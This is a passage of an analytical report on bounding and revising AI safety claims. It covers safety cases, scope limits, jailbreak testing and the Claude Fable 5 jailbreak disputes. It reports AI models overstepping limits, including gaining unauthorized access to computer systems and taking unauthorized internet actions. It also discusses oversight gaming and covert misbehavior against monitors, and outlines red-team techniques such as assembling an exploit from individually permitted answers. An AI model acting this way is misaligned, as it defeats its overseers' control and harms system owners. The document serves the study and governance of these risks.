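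Tools and scaffolding (the software that organizes a model's work) can also make up for a model's weaknesses without changing its weights. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that makes arithmetic mistakes may follow complicated instructions correctly once it has a code interpreter. The design by Foerster and colleagues was meant for security, but it also raised some smaller open models' scores by up to 19%.

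An inability claim therefore needs a margin between the best score the testers achieved, s, and the score that would count as dangerous, T. The claim requires s + Δ < T, where Δ is the most that other documents, tools, scaffolding and extra attempts could add within the claim's stated limits. Nobody can measure Δ, because it includes help that no tester thought of, but testers can get a rough idea of its size by adding help themselves and seeing how much the score rises. If a model scores 20% alone and 35% with good reference material and better tools, a threshold of 40% leaves little room for anything the testers missed, while a threshold of 80% leaves a lot.

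A model may add to the danger even when the documents in its context supply the dangerous knowledge. Someone who has complete instructions may not need a model, but a model might turn fifty scattered papers into instructions for a novice who couldn't have understood any of them. The relevant comparison is between what a person can do with the documents alone and with both the documents and the model. A margin is also more secure when the person lacks something other than information. No text in the context will give a novice laboratory skills or rare materials, though it may help them get either.

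The table lists the guarantees by the contexts they cover and what they assume.

| Guarantee | Contexts covered | Assumption relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes no action outside an allowed set | All | The enforcing software is sound, even against the model, and every action passes through it |
| Injections leak nothing that the plan alone couldn't (fence) | All untrusted text, for agents with a plan fixed in advance | Each injection makes one call, at moments that don't depend on secrets or blocked calls; the monitor controls every call and read |
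| Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan (CaMeL) | All untrusted text, but not the user's own request | The interpreter is correct, and the plan doesn't tell the agent to obey the text |
| Secrets don't affect what outsiders see (noninterference) | All untrusted inputs, for any program in the language | Labels and checks are in the right places, the program endorses nothing, and outsiders learn nothing from whether it finishes |
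| The probability of a harmful answer lies within stated bounds | One prompt | The classifier defines harm correctly; the upper bound holds only with the stated confidence |
| A disguised harmful prompt is still blocked (erase-and-check) | Every insertion of up to d tokens into a prompt the filter catches | The filter always gives the same verdict on the same text |
| At most a stated share of contexts is risky | The average over a stated distribution | The sample is random, and real use follows the distribution |
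| All k turns are safe with at least a stated probability | Every feasible path through the modeled states, with disturbances up to a stated size | The model of the conversation is accurate |
| Hidden states stay in or move toward a safe region (BarrierSteer) | No guarantee for text in any context | The trained network has learned what harm is, and the local approximations hold |
| A filter blocks every harmful meaning | None, if the filter also lets useful text through | No realistic assumption is known to be enough |
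| The model can't do a stated harmful task | Every way of using it within stated limits | The margin exceeds whatever the context, tools and scaffolding can add |

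## How to state and bound a claim

A developer who publishes a guarantee without its assumptions, or a test result without the configuration and contexts tested, claims more than the evidence supports. But each stated limit makes the claim less useful to somebody, and a general-purpose model has few natural boundaries at which to set one.

### What a scope should list

Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to contain:

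- a specification of the system and its intended deployment, including the architecture, training and safeguards, and whether people can download the weights or only use the model through an API
- the later changes that the case already covers, and those that require an updated case, such as further fine-tuning or wider access
- any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, or an excluded use like medical diagnosis

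The sample case shows how a developer might handle changes. Besides the one-year buffer for progress in prompting and scaffolding, it has a buffer for further training, measured against 10% of the computing power used in pre-training. Once improvements exceed the buffers, the developer has to write a new case. The developer can check the training figure exactly, but progress in prompting is harder to track because much of it comes from outsiders, who don't always publish it.

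Assumptions and exclusions can make a claim almost empty. If a developer assumes that nobody can jailbreak the classifier, it assumes most of what a critic would dispute. Excluding medical diagnosis from the claim doesn't stop people from describing their symptoms to a chatbot. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, and note that a developer may need to explain how it will prevent the excluded uses.

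Buhl and colleagues also worry that safety cases will tend to be very broad in scope, because companies release general-purpose models for open-ended use and nobody can assess every risk scenario individually. Developers might have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release. Buhl and colleagues would regret that, because a broad safety case would benefit both the developer and society if the developer could support it.

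*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty: companies' roles overlap. One company may build a model and also sell products that use it, while others fine-tune the model and embed it in their own systems. Developers have no standard method for listing these dependencies when they set a scope, so risks where the parts connect are easy to miss.

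Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases in this format. A GSN diagram puts the main claim at the top, with lines leading down to narrower claims and finally to evidence. Nodes beside a claim give the context and assumptions that limit it.

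In a 200-page system card, a number can appear far from its conditions. In GSN, Fable 5.1's 99.53% on harmful requests would have a context node that reads "claude.ai, near-final system prompt, production probes off". When the final prompt replaced the near-final one, a reviewer could find and recheck every claim attached to that node.

### Deciding what counts as safe enough

A claim also needs an objective. The sample objective described earlier was a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Older industries have similar objectives. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Industries that set two limits like these commonly require every reasonable mitigation for risks between them.

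AI developers more often use capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-2. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often omit outside factors, such as who might attack, which makes it hard to judge how much protection is enough.

Some developers use comparative objectives, such as showing that a new model adds little risk compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can then creep upward without anyone noticing. If each release raised the risk by 10% and still passed as "about as safe as the last one", the risk would nearly double in seven releases.

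### Detecting that the system has left its scope

Developers of automated vehicles specify the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly, called its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might include certain mapped streets, dry weather and speeds below 60 kilometers per hour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, and observes that the concept has so far been tied to features such as roads and weather.

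An operational design domain (ODD) can do more than a written scope because a vehicle can check some of the ODD's conditions while driving. If heavy rain begins, the vehicle can detect it and pull over. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents, using a hospital robot as its example. The robot may enter a badly lit corridor if it stays below a set speed, but hospital policy may bar it from a crowded corridor at certain hours even if it could get through. Outside the ODD, none of the guarantees hold, and either the robot moves to a safe state its designers planned or a person takes over.

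Software around a language model could make similar checks, though some limits are much easier to check than others.

| Limit in the claim | How software could detect a breach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and turns | Count them | After compaction, the current context is shorter than the session |
| Configuration and surface | Compare the versions of the weights, system prompt, tools and safeguards with those tested | API customers write their own prompts and change them often |
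| Type of user | Check account details, such as age | People share accounts and give false ages |
| Subject | Ask a classifier or the model itself | Either can misjudge a question |
| No attacker present | Look for signs of an attack | Attackers try to look like ordinary users |

*OffTopicEval* (September 2025) measured whether models with an assigned purpose accept the questions that fit it and refuse the rest. Even the strongest models it evaluated were far from reliable. Simple additions to the prompt substantially improved refusals, and newer models may do better. The benchmark measured what models did rather than what they recognized, so some of the models that answered an off-topic question may have recognized that it was off-topic.

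Checking contexts one at a time can also miss a gradual change in their mix, even if each is within the tested domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats guarantees under this kind of drift as an open problem.

The response to a breach needs its own evidence. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person at turn 40 could be dangerous, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Switching to another model doesn't necessarily help, because in Anthropic's coding tests the fallback model was more vulnerable to prompt injection than Fable 5.1 seemed to be. Habli and colleagues accordingly argue separately that a whole system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

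Developers could make more use of limits that software can enforce exactly. If a product never lets a conversation go past 40 turns, a test of 40-turn conversations covers every length users can reach. But if the limit appears only in a system card, most users who pass it will never know.

### What safety engineers say is missing

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the method behind it. They object mainly to the timing. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues read much of the AI literature as arguing that a model is safe to release because the developer found nothing wrong with it at that point. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part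 of the evidence.

They also criticize the structure of some arguments. In one published framework, the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. The claim also sets no limit on configuration, attacker or time.

Habli and colleagues had already criticized such safety cases for ignoring the deployment. They point out that a model's knowledge of biological threats causes harm only if someone with hostile intentions and the necessary resources uses it. A claim about harm is therefore partly about the model's surroundings, so a developer has to describe those too.

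If these critics are right, a claim about untested contexts should rest partly on how the developer built the model. For example, removing dangerous biology from the training data would, unlike a list of passed tests, give a reason to expect the model to lack this knowledge in any context that doesn't supply it, including contexts nobody tested.

Part of the disagreement is about emphasis. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document, tell developers to start it during development, and suggest comparing its estimates with real results after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss these steps, though only briefly.

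A more serious reply is that the comparison with aircraft assumes engineers know how their decisions produce safety. They can calculate a wing's strength from its shape and materials, but nobody can predict from a training recipe how a model will behave at turn 60. Records of careful development would therefore strengthen a claim but not replace tests. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with frontier AI.

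The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a different criticism, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that safety cases make people reason worse. For example, an author who has to conclude "safe enough" might start looking for evidence that fits. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The danger is probably smaller when the claim is a measured rate, because the author can publish a bad number without the whole document failing.

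### Rewriting "the model is robust to jailbreaks"

Developers of narrower systems can write much more exact claims. Habli and colleagues describe the safety requirements for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures in the area of interest, locate each to within 200 meters, and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Someone with good fire records could check all three requirements.

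"The model is robust to jailbreaks" can't be checked in the same way. Here is what a bounded version might look like for an invented model, with invented numbers:

> An automated attacker obtained prohibited help with weapons from Model A in 6 of 400 campaigns (1.5%; 95% interval 0.6% to 3.2%). The tests ran from August 3 to August 21, 2026, on the consumer chat site, using weights 3.1 and system prompt 12, with both classifiers on and memory, tools and file uploads off. Each campaign used one request, drawn at random from 5,000 that outside experts wrote in English. The attacker had up to 50 conversations per campaign, each with at most 40 turns and 60,000 tokens, and adapted to the model's replies. In 310 campaigns, at least one conversation reached 40 turns. The result does not cover the API, other languages, human attackers, or people who combine Model A with another model. It expires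 on February 28, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, prompt or classifiers, or confirms an attack that works on more than a tenth of the requests.

The reported success rate depends heavily on the unit. The attacker held nearly 20,000 conversations, so the developer could also have reported a success rate of about 0.03% per conversation. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one would mislead anyone worried about an attacker who keeps trying.

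The interval accounts for chance variation in which requests the testers drew and how the model replied, but not for stronger attackers or grading errors. In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger attacker succeeded about six times as often as a weaker one, and a similar increase here would raise the rate to 9%, far outside the interval. If the grader missed a quarter of the successes, as FAR.AI's did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the true count would be about eight and the rate 2%.

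The sentence about 310 campaigns is there because "at most 40 turns" would still be true if almost every conversation had ended by the fifth turn. A maximum length supports a claim about long conversations only if enough of the tests came close to that length.

The expiry date forces the developer to test again as attackers improve, even if nobody has reported a successful attack. It is crude, since nothing about the model changes on February 28. Six months is a guess, and a developer with good data on how quickly new attacks appear could choose a better period.

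The new version drops the word "robust", so readers have to decide whether 1.5% is low enough. That depends on what happens after a successful jailbreak. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to get this kind of help, each with the attacker's budget and skill. At 1.5%, we would expect 1.5 successes a year. To keep the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event below one in ten million, the chance that a given success leads to such an event would have to be below about one in 15 million. The jailbreak test can't show that, so the developer would also need evidence about how many attackers there are, what else they need, and how much the model's help adds.

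### Narrow claims and broad ones

Someone might talk in Hindi with a companion app that another company built on Model A's API and that has stored months of memories. The bounded claim gives this person almost no information about their situation, because it excludes the API and other languages, and the tests had memory off. A critic could fairly complain that the developer made the claim true by excluding the people it was supposed to protect.

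"The model is robust to jailbreaks" covers an app that nobody has tested, but the model's developer has no evidence that the claim holds there. The developer would make the same claim whether or not the app was well protected, so the app's owner can't tell from it whether the app is protected. The owner may even be worse off if they take the claim to mean that someone has checked.

The objection to broad claims is therefore the stronger one. The objection to narrow claims is a good reason to make more of them, covering the surfaces and languages that people use most. Developers can also choose limits that users can recognize, such as the 100-token minimum in the old model card. Few people could tell whether their question resembles those in a hidden pool of 5,000 requests.

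For claims about ordinary use, a developer could also state what share of real conversations falls within the claim's scope. Suppose tests show a failure rate of at most 1% inside the scope, and 8% of conversations fall outside it. If all of those fail, as the bound on distribution shift assumes, the overall rate could be as high as about 8.9% (0.92 × 1% + 8%). A developer who had to publish this figure couldn't improve it by excluding difficult cases from the scope, unless few users reached them. The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because attackers can choose contexts where the protection is weakest.

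Companies that build products on a model can complete a claim that the developer leaves conditional. The developer might guarantee a failure rate if a product uses a stated system prompt, keeps the classifiers on and limits conversations to 40 turns. The companion app's builder would then have to show that its app meets those conditions, and test whatever the developer hadn't covered, such as conversations in Hindi and the app's memory feature. Anthropic's advice to API developers on self-harm gives conditions but no failure rate.

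A developer may still want to give an overall judgment, and readers may want to know it. The developer can reasonably write "We think the model is safe enough for public release" if it presents this as a judgment, explains the reasoning, and doesn't cite a test result as proof.

### What European and Californian rules require

Some developers now have legal duties to state the limits of their safety claims. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

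The Code's strictest part, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The people who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also covers:

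- the versions of the model on the market and how their risks and protections differ
- assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations

The Code also requires evidence that test results are a reasonable guide to behavior outside the test. A company can provide this by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world and how varied its tests were.

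The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, new tools or further training, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and new findings that cast doubt on the tests. If the company deliberately makes a change to the model that requires an updated report, it must finish the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

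These requirements cover much of what a bounded claim needs, but most of the detail goes to the regulator. The company has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

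California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, makes more information public but requires less detail. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, supported languages and types of output, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

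California's law ties the duty to report to a model, so a new product built on unchanged weights may not trigger it. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. Under the European Code, a material change in how people use a model, or in the systems built on it, can require an updated report even if the weights stay the same. This rule would likely apply to OpenAI's dots if they undermined the justification in the original report.

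California also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Under the final law, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

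The ban covers only part of what developers say about safety. A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The ban could cover a misleading claim about jailbreaks for biological weapons, but almost certainly not one about how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager, though other laws might apply to that claim.

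The good-faith exception gives developers a reason to state the limits of the claims it covers. A company that accurately reported its configuration, attacker budget and results would have a strong defense if someone later broke the model in another way. A company that measured a 1.5% attack success rate but published only "robust to jailbreaks" would have to persuade a court that this description was reasonable.

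## When a claim is refuted and when it must be revised

Even when a developer words a claim carefully, people can disagree about whether a later finding contradicts it. Anthropic got into two such disputes in June 2026, within days of releasing Claude Fable 5. Developers also revise claims that nobody has refuted, because the evidence has weakened, the product has changed or someone has noticed a mistake.

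### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it said an outside bug bounty (a program that pays people to find weaknesses) had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also said universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. Its stated goal was to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

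Participants in the public bounty spent those 1,000 hours attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, according to Anthropic's system card. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

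The same card includes findings from AISI, which tested the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they had extended it so that the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack with tools. They could not yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, and were still working on this when Anthropic released it. AISI cautioned that these results were interim, and that the time its testers took does not show how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

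Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots as proof. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said its separate classifiers were still working, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

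On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known.

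Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. When the company tried to reproduce the results with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

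| What Anthropic had published | Later or outside evidence | Contradicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing found no universal jailbreak | Amazon's technique was narrow, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak on June 30 | No |
| Preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible | Testers made progress toward one | No |
| The classifiers should hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" | AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but could not reliably complete long attacks after two more days | Yes, if one answered question counts as a breach; otherwise no |
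| Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests | No |
| The safeguards are "robust enough for a general release" | The government restricted the model, then lifted the restriction after Anthropic added a classifier | Disputed, with no agreed test |

The expectation about "several days" appears one page before AISI's findings, so anyone who thinks the findings contradict it could have said so on the day of release. Anthropic probably meant that the classifiers would withstand attempts at a universal jailbreak, since its next sentence is about what it would do if one became public. But it did not say so, and "hold up" could mean several things.

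The dispute with Pliny was partly about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic's spokesperson used it only for something that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with high-risk activities. By June 30, Anthropic was also using it for "minor" jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers but only for requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in this category. The claim "Nobody has jailbroken Fable 5" would therefore have been true under the spokesperson's definition but false under the broader one. A developer can avoid this kind of argument by stating before release which findings it would accept as counterexamples.

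The rules about what is permitted also changed. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It therefore does on request most of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get from Fable 5, though its safeguards are still meant to stop it from writing exploits.

Anthropic argued against the suspension, saying that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic would be right if the standard were "no jailbreaks at all", because no developer is known to meet it. But the government's letter gave no details, so the standard it applied is unclear. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the jailbreak's severity was still contested in late June. Most of the public evidence that the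 severity was low comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. The company also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

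- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a narrow technique reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

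The severity of a behavior can change over time because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be level 0. Severity can also rise, since a secret technique becomes easier to obtain once someone posts it online.

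Comparing results against existing tools makes sense when deciding how urgently to respond. A safeguard that blocks what attackers can easily get elsewhere gives little protection and hinders people trying to fix vulnerabilities. On this view, taking Fable 5 offline over results that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce did its users a lot of harm while barely affecting attackers.

But suppose jailbreaks can get the same dangerous help from three companies' models. Each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other two models offer the same help. Attackers would lose that help if all three companies fixed their models, but the scores give none of them a reason to go first. This resembles the upward creep in risk that Ziosi and colleagues expect from comparative objectives.

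Saying that a capability is "available elsewhere" can also obscure differences in effort. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that needs fifty tries. Anthropic reported that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, but it did not report how many attempts they needed. Anthropic had itself released five of the eight models it names in the exploit comparison, so its own products were part of the baseline.

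CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, so that a company would no longer judge its own baseline. It also suggests different axes: universality, depth, what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it could spread. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long agent run. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although AISI's testers spent most of their time trying to get from a single reply to a long agent run.

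If a developer says its classifiers block a type of request and someone gets one through, the claim was wrong, whatever severity score the bypass receives and even if the answer is in textbooks. A harmless bypass may also be the first step toward a harmful one. The developer should record the bypass permanently and include with the severity score its date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

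The scale has already changed what Anthropic claims. Its June claim was about universal jailbreaks, but in September it said only that there was no evidence of "critical severity" ones, which also have to be easy to find. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find would have contradicted the June claim but might not contradict the September one.

### Permitted answers that add up to an exploit

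The results of Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 are harder to classify. The firm reported 11 possible jailbreaks. One was finding and fixing a vulnerability, which Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers collected answers that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as fixes and general explanations. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal.

Four of these ten sessions ended in the exploits mentioned earlier, which depended on a weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had provided. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them.

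These four sessions don't contradict the claim that Fable 5.1 gives no forbidden answers, but each contradicts the claim that nobody can use it to help build an exploit. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about harmless parts suggests that no filter on individual answers could make the second claim true.

Anthropic's expectation that less capable models could do as well on their own is a claim about capability gain. Someone could test it by giving testers the same weaker model and the same amount of time, with and without Fable 5.1. The test would need new sessions, because these ten are not a random sample: Trajectory Labs reported them as possible jailbreaks.

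The test would also need more than ten sessions with Fable 5.1 and more than ten without it. Suppose testers succeeded in four out of ten sessions with Fable 5.1 and one out of ten without it. If Fable 5.1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favor about 15% of the time. With a little over 30 sessions of each kind, a real difference of that size would usually show up clearly. Until someone runs such a test, we don't know how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

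### Revising a claim that nobody has refuted

OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card twice in September before it added the appendix on dots. According to the change log, the September 9 changes mostly affect how readers should interpret the alignment results. OpenAI explained which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident.

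OpenAI also rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. The new version reserves "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning and undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. OpenAI also clarified that it measures only the metagaming that appears in the model's written reasoning, and it removed a plot that could cause confusion.

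On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The log entry doesn't give the old scores or the size of the change, so someone who had quoted an old score can't tell from the log whether the correction matters. By then, OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment tests. It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and added a note in the main text, which makes it easier to see what changed.

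Anthropic made similar revisions to its June card. Two days after launch, it rewrote the description of the safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models, because the safeguards had changed. On June 25, it corrected the executive summary, which had described the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", the conclusion reached in the card's analysis.

Seven weeks later, the company deliberately changed the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. In three incidents disclosed on July 30, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and an outside evaluator had mistakenly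 left internet access on. On August 4, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test that intentionally gave it access.

These incidents didn't refute the earlier rating, which was about much more serious harm. But they were new evidence about how far to trust the arguments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* instead concludes that the change reflects uncertainty and not new evidence.

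An example with invented numbers shows how this can raise a risk estimate. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its safety argument is sound. If it is sound, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. If an incident lowers the developer's confidence in the argument to 80%, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 500, even though the argument still gives a figure of 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Anthropic's ratings are words, so outsiders can't tell how large a change it made.

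In the September card, Anthropic reviewed each claim in the Risk Report's argument. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving secretly. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, one test of this ability. Anthropic judged that the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it had started using a stronger model as its monitor, so the claim now depends on that monitor. Other parts of the argument depend on the claim, because seeing no misbehavior is reassuring only if the model couldn't easily have hidden it.

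Anthropic also judged its evidence from internal use somewhat weaker than before, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of the August report. Readers can tell from this modest revision which part of the argument lost support.

An outside reviewer can show that a claim lacks support without finding a counterexample. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI systems doing AI research. It wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The conclusion could still be true, but Anthropic would need better evidence to support it.

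The known number of past failures can also change. Anthropic had found the three July incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and when the company examined these in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's July statement that it had found three incidents was true, but it would have been wrong to conclude that only three had occurred.

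### Deciding in advance when to revise

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, recommends attaching "safety performance indicators", which are measurements with thresholds, to the claims in a safety case. For example, a safety case might assume that the cars' sensors lose track of a pedestrian at most once in a million kilometers. If the cars record three such lapses in their first 100,000 kilometers, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, even if they haven't hit anyone.

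Cârlan and colleagues apply this idea to AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They propose a partly automated system that links the claims in a safety case to the current state of the model and to indicators like Koopman's. When something changes, the system helps the developer find the claims that need review. They stress that the original argument still has to be correct. An indicator also can't warn about an assumption nobody wrote down.

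For a chatbot tested in conversations of up to 40 turns, the indicators might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Assumption | Indicator | Review the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| Few conversations go past 40 turns | Share of real conversations that do | It passes 2% in a week |
| The classifiers check every message | Share of messages they did not check | It passes 1 in 100,000 |
| The grader catches most failures | Share of known failures it catches in a monthly check | It drops below 90% |
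| No attack works on many requests | Share of test requests on which a newly reported attack works | It passes 10% |

Some of these are easy to measure, but developers can still overlook them. According to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its biology filters were off. A daily count of unchecked messages could have revealed a gap that large almost immediately.

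Setting a threshold for failure rates involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed increases. Suppose a claim allows failures in 1% of conversations, and the developer checks 500 random conversations a week, so we would expect five failures. An alarm set at ten failures would go off by chance once or twice a year, and if the true rate doubled, it would have about a 54% chance of going off in any given week. Raising the threshold to twelve reduces false alarms to about one every three or four years, but lowers the weekly chance of detecting a doubled rate to about 30%.

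A developer can plan more precisely for changes it makes itself. A longer context window, a new tool or a memory feature exposes the model to contexts that the old tests did not cover, so the developer can require new tests before enabling it. Loosening safeguards should also trigger a review. After launch, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, and tests of the stricter version don't automatically apply to the new one.

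In June, Anthropic called its claude.ai results for Fable 5 a "point-in-time snapshot", because system prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from models. The results were out of date by the September card, in which Fable 5's rate of harmless responses on claude.ai was 99.54%, up from 98.51% in the June card. Failures had fallen by about two thirds. The API rate was 96.94% in both cards, so the difference probably comes from the claude.ai setup and not from the questions.

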